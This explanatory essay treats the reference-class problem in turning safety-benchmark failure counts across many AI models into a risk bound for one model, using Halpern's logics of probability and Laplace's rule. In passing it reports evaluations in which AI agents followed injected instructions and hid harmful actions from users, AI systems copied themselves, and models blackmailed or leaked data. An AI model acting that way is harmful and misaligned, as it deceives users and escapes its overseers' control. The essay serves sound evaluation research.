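# The reference-class problem in bounding one AI model's risk from benchmark results across many models

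## The inference from many tested models to one

The reference-class problem is an old difficulty in probability theory. Any single thing belongs to many groups with different records, so the probability assigned to it depends on which group is used. For example, a life insurer assessing a fifty-year-old smoker who runs marathons would find three different death rates for fifty-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners. The group the insurer uses is the reference class. The same problem arises when someone uses test results from many AI models as evidence of how risky one particular model is.

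The tests are mostly safety benchmarks. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks, with a method for scoring the responses, that evaluators use to find out how often AI models do something unwanted, such as helping with a crime or leaking private data. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of AI institutes, calls each question a test item and each attempt at it a trial. Evaluators often run several trials per item because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. A person, a program or (very often now) another language model then applies a scoring rule to determine which responses count as failures.

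*SSP-Bench* (2026) uses the usual formal definition of a model's score. Each response scores 1 if it is acceptable and 0 otherwise, and the model's score is the average over all the prompts. The failure rate, which is the share of trials in which the model shows the unwanted behaviour, is one minus that score.

A failure rate means little without the test and scoring rule that produced it. *The Shadow Self* (2026) ran 21 models through 1,396 scenarios and reported failure rates for GPT-4.1 of 0.35% on blackmail and 36.63% on disclosing sensitive data. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a stricter judge that flags borderline answers raises the rate without any change in the model.

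Even what counts as a trial needs to be stated. In Kaur's example, the document Anthropic published about its model Claude 2 reported harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not say how many of them were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of harmful responses, which is the more relevant figure because users receive individual responses.

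### The argument in four lines

With those terms in place, the inference from many models to one looks like this:

1. Of N tested models in a class, k showed the behaviour.
2. This model belongs to the class.
3. Nothing relevant sets this model apart from the others.
4. So the probability that this model shows the behaviour is at most u.

The number u is calculated from k and N, as explained below. Philosophers call the step to line 4 direct inference, which means reasoning from a proportion in a class to a probability for one member. It is a respectable kind of reasoning, and insurance depends on it. But it requires more than arithmetic, because line 1 is a count of models and line 4 is a degree of belief about one of them.

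*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) makes a related distinction in a checklist for researchers. A claim that at least one model behaved in a certain way at a certain time is an existence proof. A claim that the behaviour could be expected at some future time, or that a model or set of models has some trait, is a generalisation. Line 1 is close to an existence proof, since it only records what happened. Line 4 is a generalisation that depends on lines 2 and 3.

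The wording of benchmark reports makes it easy to miss the gap between an observed frequency and a probability. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) use pass-or-fail proportions as their main or only measure. Some benchmarks then present these proportions as probabilities of unsafe behaviour. Yu and colleagues prefer the term "observed frequency", which seems right because evaluators have measured only a frequency and still have to justify treating it as a probability.

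### Three numbers behind "pass rate across models"

Line 1 is also ambiguous. A "pass rate across models", or the corresponding failure rate, can be any of three numbers, which can differ greatly. One dataset, from a public competition held by the security company Gray Swan, gives all three.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 participants attacked 13 models by planting instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works, such as an email or a web page. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no clue of it. Excluding duplicates, 8,648 of the 271,588 attempts succeeded.

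The failure rates of individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The class frequency, the share of models that show the behaviour, was 100% (13 out of 13) if one successful attack is enough to count. The pooled rate, the share of all attempts on all models that succeeded, was 3.2%. Both 3.2% and 100% are therefore correct answers to the question of how often "the models" failed.

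The class frequency depends heavily on the criterion for showing the behaviour. If a single failure is enough, repeated attempts alone will push the frequency towards 100%, because even a model that fails in 0.5% of independent attempts has less than a 1% chance of completing a thousand without a failure. If the criterion is instead a failure rate above 5%, Claude Opus 4.5 is no longer counted as showing the behaviour.

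When each model gets only a few trials, a count of the models that succeeded can leave out some that are capable of the task. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), 11 of 32 AI systems made a running, separate copy of themselves at least once in ten attempts. That count treats a system that succeeded once the same as one that succeeded seven times. It can also miss systems that succeed rarely, because a system with a true success rate of 5% would fail all ten trials about 60% of the time.

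The pooled rate is an average of the models' failure rates, weighted by how many trials each model received. Participants in the competition could switch freely between models, whose names the organisers had disguised, and Dziemian and colleagues warn that the effort was uneven. If the same people had moved some of their attempts from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded at the same rate against each as before, the pooled rate would have fallen even though no model had become safer.

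Of the three numbers, only the class frequency fits the four-line argument, because line 4 is about whether a model shows the behaviour at all. Predicting how often a model will fail in use requires that model's failure rate. The pooled rate describes a trial picked at random from the evaluators' records, and it is hard to think of a decision about one model that would depend on it.

### What a clean record rules out

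The inference is most tempting when nothing went wrong (k = 0). The observed frequency is then zero, but the true rate may still be above zero, and statisticians have a standard way to calculate how high it could plausibly be. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this limit for small drug trials in which no patient suffers the side effect.

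Suppose the true rate is p and there are n independent trials. The chance that none of them shows a failure is (1 − p)^n. Now raise p until that chance has fallen to 5%, and call the value u. Then (1 − u)^n = 0.05, which gives

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the failure rate were above u, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. This u is the exact 95% upper bound for zero failures, a special case of the interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. When there are k failures, the evaluator instead finds the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance. For the 11 of 32 systems that copied themselves, the upper bound is about 50%.

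With zero failures, u is roughly 3/n. Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − u) = ln 0.05, where the right-hand side is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − u) is close to −u for small u. This approximation is called the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who report no complications in series of more than 30 patients. Drug-safety staff also use it, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as a regulatory requirement for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

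The same formula applies whatever one counts as n, so the bound depends on that choice. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174, for a model that answers all 520 without a failure. If instead 30 models go through a benchmark and none shows the behaviour, n is 30 and the bound is 9.5%.

| One trial is | Clean trials | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three | The bound is about |
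|---|---|---|---|---|
| one prompt to one model | 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% | that model's failure rate |
| one model | 30 | 9.5% | 10% | the class frequency |
| one prompt to any of 30 models | 15,600 | 0.019% | 0.019% | the pooled rate |

Testing each of the 30 models on more prompts makes the verdict on each model more reliable, but it does not change the 9.5% figure, because the sample is still 30 models.

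The last row shows the error of counting prompts instead of models. Thirty models with 520 prompts each give 15,600 clean trials, and the formula returns a bound about 500 times smaller than the one based on 30 models. But the formula assumes independent trials, and 520 prompts to the same model are not independent evidence about the class. Suppose one model in twenty fails on half of all prompts and the rest never fail. A random draw of 30 models would miss every bad one about 21% of the time, and the evaluators would then see 15,600 clean trials. If every model in the class were tested equally, the pooled failure rate would be 2.5%, about 130 times the supposed bound.

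Bounds on the class frequency are therefore loose in practice. Carter and Woolson also use the formula to find how many clean trials a given bound requires, and a bound of 1% requires 299. A benchmark can easily include that many prompts, but testing that many models is much harder. The studies above tested 13, 21 and 32 models. Even if every model had tested clean, the bounds on the class frequency would have been 20.6%, 13.3% and 8.9%.

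NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US standards agency published in February 2026, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The 0.57% bound applies to the wider population. The model had no failures on the 520 prompts themselves, and the bound is useful only if those prompts can be treated as a sample of that population. The same distinction applies to the 30 models, though NIST discusses questions, not models. The class frequency among the 30 is zero, and the 9.5% bound applies to a larger class from which they are assumed to be a random draw.

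The population of "similar questions" can be narrower than the phrase suggests. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), one model gave no unsafe responses to 75 English prompts, so the formula bounds its failure rate at 3.9%. The same prompts in five other languages, including Swahili and Bengali, drew 35 unsafe responses in 375 trials, or 9.3%. The English bound could be correct for English prompts without showing how often the model would respond unsafely in Bengali.

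The upper bound u depends on the number of models tested as well as the number that failed, so it should not be read as the probability itself. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using a 95% upper bound as a cautious stand-in for the probability can backfire in later calculations. For example, thirty clean models from one class give a bound of 9.5%, and three hundred from another give 1.0%. A regulator who took these bounds for probabilities would treat the first class as nearly ten times as dangerous as the second, when the only known difference is that fewer of its models had been tested.

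Neither bound yet concerns an untested model. The 0.57% is about a model that has already been tested, and the 9.5% is about a proportion in a class. Applying the 9.5% to a new model requires lines 2 and 3 of the argument and a principle that justifies the step to line 4. The discussion below starts with that step, using the logician Joseph Halpern's account of when a proportion may serve as a probability. It then covers the choice of class (line 2), whether the tested models represent the next one and how much they differ from one another (line 1), and what happens once the new model has its own test results (line 3).

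## Proportions in a class and probabilities for one member

The four-line argument starts with a frequency among models and ends with a probability for one of them. Halpern (1989), in *An Analysis of First-Order Logics of Probability*, used birds to show that these are different kinds of statement. "The probability that a randomly chosen bird flies is greater than 0.9" gives statistical information about birds. The claim that Tweety, a particular bird, flies with a probability above 0.9 expresses how strongly someone believes that Tweety flies. A person who has just seen Tweety's broken wing can accept the first claim and reject the second.

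The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had drawn the same distinction in 1950, as Weitkämper recounts in *Probabilities of the third type* (2022). Carnap's numbering was the reverse of Halpern's, with "probability₁" for degree of belief and "probability₂" for relative frequency. Halpern built a separate logic for each kind and a third that combines them.

### Weights on the members of a class

Speranski and Grefenshtein (2026), in *On the complexity of first-order logics of probability*, restate Halpern's definitions in current notation. A structure for class-level probability, which Halpern calls type 1, has three parts, ⟨D, π, p⟩:

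- D is the domain, a set of individuals such as birds or AI models.
- π is an interpretation, which fixes the properties that each individual has.
- p gives each individual a weight. The weights add up to 1, and each one is the chance of drawing that individual at random.

The probability of a property F is the total weight of the individuals that have it:

Px(F(x)) = the sum of p(d) over every d in D that has property F.

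In Px(Black(x)), the x after the P is a variable that ranges over the whole domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the example of a vase with five black marbles and four white ones. If each marble has a weight of 1/9, Px(Black(x)) = 5/9.

Most domains also contain individuals that a claim is not about. To express "more than 75% of all birds fly" in a domain that includes fish, one adds up the weight of the birds that fly and divides it by the weight of all the birds. The notation for this is Px(Fly(x) | Bird(x)) > 3/4, where the bar means "given". The corresponding claim about AI models, "10% of the models in class C fail", becomes

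Px(Fail(x) | C(x)) = 0.1,

where Fail(x) means that model x shows the unwanted behaviour under the stated criterion.

For one named model, Y, the same kind of probability can only be 0 or 1. By the definition, Px(Fail(Y)) is the total weight of the individuals d for which the sentence "Y fails" is true. That sentence has no x in it, so its truth does not depend on which individual one draws. The total weight is therefore 1 if Y fails and 0 if it does not.

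Halpern proved that the class-level probability of any sentence with no free variables is either 0 or 1. The result is Lemma 2.3 of the journal version, *An analysis of first-order logics of probability* (Halpern, 1990), and a reviewer of that article remarks that "we often know not which" of the two values is right. For a named model, the class-level probability of failure is 1 if the model fails and 0 if it doesn't. An evaluator who doesn't know whether the model fails therefore doesn't know this probability either, so it is useless as a measure of uncertainty.

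A named model can still have a probability between 0 and 1 if the domain consists of trials. "Model Y fails in 10% of trials" becomes Pt(Fails(Y, t)) = 0.1, where t ranges over trials and Y stays fixed. A model's failure rate is therefore a class-level probability, where the class is a set of trials. The sentence "model Y fails with probability 10%" can mean either this or that someone is 10% confident that Y is one of the models that show the behaviour. Line 4 of the argument and the rest of this section use the second meaning.

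The weights in a class-level structure need not be equal. According to the reviewer, Halpern allowed unequal weights mainly to cover the case where someone picks an urn and then picks a ball from it. Each ball in a nearly empty urn then has a better chance of being picked than each ball in a full one.

The same issue arises with benchmark records. Suppose model A failed 9 of 900 trials and model B failed 10 of 100. If one picks one of the 1,000 trials at random, the probability that it is a failure is the pooled rate of 19 in 1,000, or 1.9%. If one instead tosses a coin to pick a model and then picks one of its trials at random, the probability is 5.5%, the average of 1% and 10%. Both are valid class-level probabilities for the same data.

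The reviewer would rather keep equal weights and treat each urn-ball pair as one individual. That works if all the urns hold the same number of balls. But here model A has 900 pairs and model B has 100, so equal weights give 1.9% again. Halpern's unequal weights seem better.

### Weights on possible worlds

For a degree of belief about one named individual, Halpern moves the weights from the individuals to possible worlds. A possible world is one complete way that things could be, as far as the relevant properties go. A structure for instance-level probability (Halpern's type 2) has four parts, ⟨D, Ω, π, p⟩. D is again the set of individuals, and Ω is the set of possible worlds. The interpretation π now varies from world to world, so that Tweety may fly in one and not in another. The weights p belong to the worlds and add up to 1. For a named individual a,

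P(F(a)) = the sum of p(ω) over every world ω in which a has property F.

"Model Y fails with probability 10%" becomes

P(Fail(Y)) = 0.1.

There is no x after this P, because the thing that varies is the world and not the individual.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a second vase. Someone puts in four white marbles, four black ones, and then a ninth called "last", which is white in one possible world and black in the other. If each world has a weight of 1/2, the probability that "last" is black is 1/2. The share of black marbles is 4/9 in one world and 5/9 in the other, so it isn't 1/2 in either.

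The two numbers can also be much further apart. Suppose a class has ten models, including Y, and an evaluator knows that exactly one of them fails, but not which one. This gives ten possible worlds, one for each model that could be the one that fails, and the class frequency is 10% in all of them. If the evaluator gives each world a weight of 0.1, then P(Fail(Y)) is also 0.1. But if Y's developer skipped most of the safety training, the evaluator might give a weight of 0.55 to the world in which Y fails and 0.05 to each of the other nine. The probability that Y fails is then 55%, although the class frequency is still 10%.

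### Why a proportion is not a belief about every member

*On Probability Distributions Over Possible Worlds* (Bacchus, 2013), a paper that dates from 1988, considers the sentence "More than 90% of all birds fly". It goes through the obvious ways to express this proportion as some sort of belief instead of a class-level probability, and none of them works.

One way is to assign a probability above 0.9 to the statement that all birds fly. But anyone who thinks there is more than a 10% chance that at least one flightless bird exists has to give that statement a probability below 0.9. The evaluator of the ten models knows that 90% of them pass, so the evaluator also knows that "all of them pass" is false.

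Another way is to claim that, for every individual x, the probability that x flies, given that x is a bird, is above 0.9. A single known exception makes this false, even if well over 90% of birds fly. In Bacchus's example, someone believes that a particular individual is a bird but that it cannot fly because it is an ostrich.

The self-replication tests that Pan and colleagues ran are an extreme case, because the class frequency is the wrong probability for every system. In the tests, 11 of the 32 systems copied themselves, a frequency of 34%. But someone who has read the results gives "this system copied itself in the test" a probability of 1 for those 11 systems and 0 for the other 21.

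According to Bacchus, the translation fails because it is about *every* x, while a proportion is about a *random* x. A logic that assigns probabilities only to possible worlds has no random x, so Bacchus and Halpern both added one.

Treating a proportion as a claim about every member can also rule out sensible beliefs. Bacchus considers two rules of this kind: any given bird almost certainly flies, and any given penguin almost certainly doesn't. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a particular animal is a penguin. All penguins are birds, so the animal is a bird with a probability of at least 0.9. Ignoring the tiny chance of a flying penguin, it can fly only if it is not a penguin, which has a probability of 0.1. The probability that it flies, given that it is a bird, is therefore at most 0.1/0.9, or about 11%, but the rule for birds requires almost 100%. To keep both rules, one could never be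 much more than 50% sure that any particular animal is a penguin.

Bacchus wrongly infers that one could not be confident that penguins exist. If ten animals each had an independent 50% chance of being a penguin, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one was. But it is still a problem if one can't be confident that a particular animal is a penguin. If copies with their safety training removed almost always fail, an evaluator who turned "almost all models in this class are safe" into a rule about each model could not also be confident that a particular model was such a copy.

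### Questions about classes and questions about individuals

Researchers in statistical-relational learning adopted the distinction from logic. This branch of machine learning fits probabilistic models to databases of linked individuals, such as students and their courses. In *Modelling Relational Statistics With Bayes Nets*, Schulte, Khosravi and colleagues (2012) assign class-level probabilities to formulas with variables, such as Flies(X), and instance-level probabilities to formulas that contain only names, such as Flies(tweety).

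They also observe that most work in the field has dealt with named individuals, and Weitkämper likewise finds that the great majority of current systems assign probabilities to possible worlds. But many users want to know about a class. *Learning Class-Level Bayes Nets for Relational Data* (2008) gives the example of an anonymised database of police crime records, which users can usefully search for general risk factors but could not ethically use to predict which person committed which crime.

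A Bayes net can be used for either kind of question. It is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable given the ones that point to it. *Modelling relational statistics with Bayes Nets* (Schulte, Khosravi and colleagues, 2013), the longer version of the workshop paper, gives a small example about a social network. Half of the people are women, and the probability that two randomly chosen people are friends is 10%. If Y is a woman and X is her friend, the probability that X is also a woman is 70%.

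Schulte and colleagues interpret such a net using what they call random-selection semantics, in which X and Y stand for two people drawn independently at random. This is Halpern's class-level probability with two variables, so the resulting numbers don't describe any particular person. The chance that both people are women and that they are friends is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 3.5%. Dividing this by the 10% of pairs who are friends gives the share of *friendships* in which both friends are women, 35%. In the net, 80% of women drink coffee, so the chance that two random people are both women, are friends, and that the first drinks coffee is 2.8%.

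The older reading is the grounding semantics, which treats the net as a template. Each named person gets a copy of each variable, so gender(X) becomes gender(sam), gender(rozita) and so on, and the copies are connected according to who is friends with whom. The resulting network is for questions about individuals. For example, Schulte and colleagues ask how probable it is that Sam is a woman, given that Sam's three friends are a woman, Rozita, and two men, Ali and Victor.

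The 70% figure doesn't settle that, because it applies to a person with one randomly chosen friend, and Sam has three whose genders give conflicting evidence. Merging evidence from several friends requires a further rule, which people in the field call the combining problem. The copies can also form a loop, since Anna's gender is evidence about Bob's and Bob's is evidence about Anna's, and a Bayes net may not contain loops. Random selection avoids both problems because it never makes the copies, but it gives no answer about Sam.

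Schulte and colleagues used four databases to test how well Markov logic networks, a popular type of system built for questions about named individuals, answer questions about classes. To get a class proportion from a network, they added an individual that did not occur in the data and used the network's probability for that individual as the proportion. The answers were off by 8.6 to 14.2 percentage points on average, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 for their own Bayes nets.

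The comparison shows that an instance-level system can give poor answers about the population it was fitted to. It isn't evidence that such a system can never give a good proportion, because the comparison favours the Bayes nets. Schulte and colleagues had set the nets' probabilities directly from the frequencies in the same databases.

### Beliefs about a proportion

Evaluators usually don't know the class frequency for certain, so they also need a way to express beliefs about it. Halpern's combined logic (type 3) provides one. Its structures have weights on the individuals and weights on the possible worlds. To find the probability that fewer than 10% of models fail, one works out the proportion in each world separately and then adds up the weights of the worlds in which it is below 10%. The claim that this probability is at least 95% looks like this:

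P( Px(Fail(x)) < 0.1 ) ≥ 0.95.

Weitkämper gives the example of a forecast that, in an epidemic, there is at least a 10% chance that over 60% of people will have caught the disease by the end of the year. The 60% is a share of people, and the 10% is a degree of belief about that share.

The 95% upper bound of 9.5% for thirty clean models is based only on how probable that record is at different class frequencies. A degree of belief about the class frequency also depends on what the evaluator believed before seeing the results, so the bound alone does not establish a 95% probability that the frequency is below 9.5%. If an evaluator starts by treating every class frequency from 0 to 100% as equally likely, thirty clean models make it 95.5% probable that the true frequency is below 9.5%. An evaluator who initially gave more weight to high frequencies would arrive at a lower probability.

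The combined logic allows the two kinds of probability to differ. In the example of the ten models, Px(Fail(x)) = 0.1 and P(Fail(Y)) = 0.55 are both true in the same structure. Deriving the second probability from the first requires an additional rule, such as Halpern's instantiation principle.

Weitkämper uses the combined approach for a different purpose, to carry results from a small population to a large one. Suppose that 100 individuals in a population of 1,000 have a property R, and 100 have a property Q. A standard kind of model, relational logistic regression, makes the probability of Q depend on the *number* n of individuals that have R:

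probability of Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−wn)),

where w is a parameter that one fits to the data. To save effort, a researcher fits it on a sample of 100 individuals, of whom 10 have R and 10 have Q. The probability should come out at 10%, and with n = 10 this requires a w of about −0.22. In the full population n is 100, and the same w gives a probability of less than one in a billion. The true share is still 10%.

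The error disappears if the probability depends on the *proportion* of individuals that have R. That proportion is 0.1 in both the sample and the full population, so a w of about −22 is right for both. Weitkämper's own system, functional lifted Bayesian networks, does this by placing class-level proportions inside a model that assigns probabilities to possible worlds. Weitkämper shows that smaller samples then give consistent estimates of the parameters for a large population.

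That guarantee applies to random samples. An evaluator who generalizes from 30 tested models to several hundred released ones is also reasoning from a small population to a large one, but the 30 are rarely a random sample.

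## Halpern's instantiation principle and what it requires

Halpern proposed a rule for getting from a class frequency to a degree of belief about one member. Suppose 90% of birds fly, and someone has heard of a bird called Tweety but knows nothing else about it. According to the rule, that person should be 90% confident that Tweety flies. Schulte (2012), in *Marginal Probabilities for Instances and Classes*, writes the rule like this:

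P(Flies(X) | Bird(X)) = 90% → P(Flies(Tweety) | Bird(Tweety)) = 90%.

The left side is a class-level probability, and the right side has a name in place of the X. Logicians call this replacement "instantiation". Gao and Zhu call the rule the Halpern instantiation principle in their lecture slides, *From Relational Statistics to Degrees of Belief*. Schulte calls it the marginal equivalence principle. A marginal probability, in this sense, depends only on an individual's class.

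Halpern and Schulte wrote about birds and university courses, but the same step for an AI model Y in class C would go from Px(Fail(x) | C(x)) = 0.1 to P(Fail(Y) | C(Y)) = 0.1. If 10% of the models in the class fail, and we know only that Y is one of them, we should be 10% confident that Y fails. Line 4 of the four-line argument needs a principle of this kind.

The laws of probability don't entail Halpern's instantiation principle, so it needs arguments of its own. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) points out that the only necessary connection between proportions and degrees of belief is that both obey the axioms of probability.

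### The case for the principle

Schulte gives three arguments for the principle. The simplest is that someone who knows only an individual's class has no reason to treat that individual differently from any other member, so the answer can depend only on the class. Recommender systems face this situation when a new user signs up. With no viewing history to use, they have to rely on what is popular in general.

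An evaluator who knows that exactly k of N models fail, and who gives each model the same probability q of failing, must set q to the class frequency, k/N. The expected number of failures is N × q, and this must equal k because the evaluator already knows that k models fail.

The weak point is the assumption that we have no reason to treat individuals differently. Schulte's recommender system also uses a new user's demographics, on the grounds that men like action movies, for example. So we can have a reason to treat users differently even when they have only just signed up.

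Schulte also argues from accuracy. One common way to grade a system's predictions is to take the logarithm of the probability that it gave to each actual outcome and add these up over all the individuals. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. If k of N models fail and the system gives every model the same probability q, then

score = k × ln q + (N − k) × ln(1 − q),

which is highest when q = k/N. In the earlier example of ten models of which exactly one fails, predicting 10% for each gives a score of −3.25. Predicting 50% gives −6.93, and predicting 1% gives −4.70.

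This result depends on giving every model the same probability, as Schulte acknowledges. The evaluator who had heard that Y's developer skipped most of the safety training gave Y a 55% probability and each of the other nine 5%. If Y is the one that fails, those predictions score −1.06, much better than the class frequency's −3.25. If a different model fails, they score −4.20, which is worse. So the class frequency is the best *single* number to use for every model, but someone with good information about individual models can score better.

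The score is also best when the stated probability matches the frequency among the models being predicted. For a forecast, those are future models, whose frequency may differ from the one evaluators measured.

Schulte's remaining argument is that models in wide use already satisfy the principle. A simple statistical model fitted to a table of courses, half of them difficult, will give a new course a 50% chance of being difficult, and hardly anyone would think this needed defending. Matrix factorisation, a method that describes each user and each film by hidden scores inferred from the ratings, typically gives the class frequency too. Schulte then makes a better point about a database that also records which students take which courses. If a question about a new course uses none of that information, it is hard to see why its presence in the database should change the answer.

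Common practice is weak evidence for a principle, though, and here the practice is mixed. The Markov logic networks that Schulte and colleagues tested missed the class frequencies by a wide margin when asked about new individuals with no data beyond their type. Those are violations of the instantiation principle, in one of the most popular kinds of system in the field. (The fault could lie in how the networks were fitted and not in the type of system. Schulte's paper leaves open whether such networks can satisfy the principle.)

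 Bacchus and colleagues offer a more persuasive argument than any of these three, because they derive the number from a more basic assumption. Their random-worlds method takes every possible world that fits what a person knows and treats all of them as equally likely. In their example, a doctor knows that a patient called Eric has jaundice and that 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis. A miniature version has five patients with jaundice, four of whom have hepatitis. That leaves five possible worlds, one for each patient who could be the exception. Eric has hepatitis in four of the five, so the probability is 80%. (The full method works with approximate proportions and lets the number of individuals grow very large.)

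Equal weights are reasonable only if the doctor has no other information that favours some worlds over others. Bacchus and colleagues therefore assume that the doctor's knowledge base contains everything the doctor knows.

The method also needs a proportion to start from. Suppose an evaluator doesn't know what proportion of a class fails, only that all 30 tested models passed. Every pattern of passes and failures among the untested models is a possible world. If all these worlds are equally likely, the next model has a 50% chance of failing, the same as before the tests. Bacchus and colleagues consider learning very important, but they concentrate on the step from known statistics to individuals. An evaluator therefore needs another way to learn from the 30 results.

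### How a sensible rule can break the principle

A system can violate the instantiation principle even when each of its rules looks reasonable. Schulte shows this with an imaginary university with two students, Anna and Bob, where half the courses are difficult. Each student has a 50% chance of being highly intelligent and a 50% chance of taking any given course. The system uses an "or-rule": a course is difficult if and only if at least one of them is highly intelligent and takes it.

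The rule gives no answer for a course that neither student takes, so the system needs a default probability for that case. Schulte sets it to 1/4. The probability that a new course is difficult then works out as follows:

| Students taking the course | Probability of this number | Probability that the course is difficult | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1/4 (the default) | 1/16 |
| One | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
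| Both | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/16 |

The products add up to 1/2, the class frequency, only because Schulte chose the default to make them match. Most people would probably have chosen 1/2 as the default, since half of all courses are difficult and there are no students to give further evidence. The total would then be 1/8 + 1/4 + 3/16 = 9/16, or 0.5625. The system would overstate the chance that a new course is difficult by more than six percentage points, and checking the rules one at a time would not reveal the error.

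Having no students is itself a fact about a course, so the default of 1/2 is not an application of the instantiation principle, though it looks like one. Under the or-rule, 58% of the courses with at least one student are difficult. If half of all courses are difficult, then only 25% of the courses without students are difficult.

With a third student of the same kind, no default would work. The chance that at least one highly intelligent student takes the course would be 1 − (3/4)³, or 58%. That is above one half, so the or-rule itself would be incompatible with the class frequency.

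Averaging avoids the problem in this example. Suppose the system makes one prediction from Anna's data and another from Bob's, and takes the average. Each prediction has an expected value of 1/2, so the average does too, whether or not the predictions are independent. Schulte leaves open whether averaging works for every structure.

The same mistake could occur in a risk assessment of AI models. A checklist might rate a model as unsafe if it has at least one of several warning signs, and assign a default probability to models that nobody has inspected. Even if each item looks sensible, the checklist could rate far more models as unsafe than actually are. Evaluators who know the class frequency can check for this by averaging the checklist's probabilities over the whole class and comparing the result with that frequency.

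### Miller's principle and rigid names

Halpern proved that, under a certain condition, the instantiation principle is equivalent to Miller's principle, which Schulte describes as long accepted by probability theorists. Miller's principle is about what to believe about an individual, given the value of the class frequency:

P( Fail(Y) | Px(Fail(x)) = r ) = r, for every value of r.

For example, an evaluator who learns that 20% of a class fails, and nothing else, should become 20% confident that Y fails.

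The condition concerns whether an expression is rigid, meaning that it refers to the same thing in every possible world. "Claude Opus 4.5" is rigid because it names one particular model. "The most capable model of next year" is not rigid, because it refers to different companies' models in different possible worlds.

By Theorem 4.5 of *An analysis of first-order logics of probability*, the equivalence requires every predicate and function symbol in the formula to be rigid except the individual's name. Applied to AI models, this means that the same models must fail in every possible world, while the name may refer to different models in different worlds. Schulte mentions in a footnote that the equivalence assumes "rigid designators", which sounds as if the name has to be rigid.

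If the same models fail in every world, the class frequency is also the same in every world, so being told its value adds nothing and the two principles amount to the same requirement. But if Y also referred to the same model in every world, Y would fail in all of them or none, and its probability of failing could only be 1 or 0. Any uncertainty about whether Y fails must therefore be uncertainty about which model Y is.

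"The most capable model of next year" therefore meets the theorem's condition. The class frequency may still be the wrong probability for it, because the theorem shows only that the two principles are equivalent. Suppose ten models will come out next year and an evaluator knows which one fails. If all ten are equally likely to be the most capable, there is a 10% chance that the most capable one fails. If the failing model has a 40% chance of being the most capable, that chance is 40%. The class frequency of 10% is right for a model drawn at random, but it can be wrong for the most capable model if capability is related to failure.

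A rigid name such as Claude Opus 4.5 refers to the same model in every world, so the uncertainty has to be about whether that model fails. The set of failing models must then vary between worlds, which doesn't meet the theorem's condition. This variation isn't a problem if the frequency of failure in the class is the same in every world, as when exactly one of ten models fails but the evaluator doesn't know which.

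The two principles give different results when the class frequency also varies. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that no models in the class fail and a 50% chance that 20% of them do. By Miller's principle, the probability that Y fails is 0 in the first case and 20% in the second, or 10% overall. But the class frequency isn't 10% in either case, so the equation P(Fail(Y)) = Px(Fail(x)) is false in every possible world.

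Miller's principle is thus the more useful of the two for AI evaluators, who have usually tested a sample of models and don't know the frequency in the whole class. Under this principle, they use the expected value of the class frequency, which is the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities.

### From thirty clean models to the next one

In their slides, Gao and Zhu start from "0% of planes have crashed because of a turbulence" and derive a 0% probability that Flight 3202 to Brussels will crash for that reason. This step is valid if 0% is the proportion among all flights, including Flight 3202, but a record of past flights is only a sample. A probability of exactly zero could also never be revised, because Bayes' theorem updates a probability by multiplying it, and zero times anything is zero.

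The same goes for 30 clean models. The observed frequency is 0%, but the evaluator needs the expected value of the true class frequency, which depends on what the evaluator believed before the tests. Pierre-Simon Laplace's classic solution starts by treating every frequency from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

If the class frequency is f, the chance that 30 randomly drawn models all pass is (1 − f)^30. Averaged over all values of f, this comes to 1/31. The chance that 31 models all pass is 1/32, by the same calculation. So if 30 models have passed, the probability that the next one will also pass is 1/32 divided by 1/31, or 31/32. That leaves a probability of 1/32, or 3.1%, that it will fail. The general formula, for k failures among n models, is

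probability that the next model fails = (k + 1) / (n + 2),

which statisticians call the rule of succession.

The 95% upper bound for the same 30 models is 9.5%, about three times as high. The 3.1% is lower because it averages over all the possible class frequencies, including the many below 9.5%. By Miller's principle, this average is the probability to assign to the next model.

According to line 4 of the four-line argument, the probability that this model fails is at most u. This is true with Laplace's starting point, which gives a probability of 3.1%, below the bound of 9.5%. But it doesn't follow from the bound alone. An evaluator who is 95% sure that the class frequency is at most 9.5% still has to account for the other 5%. In the most extreme case, there is a 95% chance that the frequency is 9.5% and a 5% chance that every model fails, so the probability that the next model fails is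 14%.

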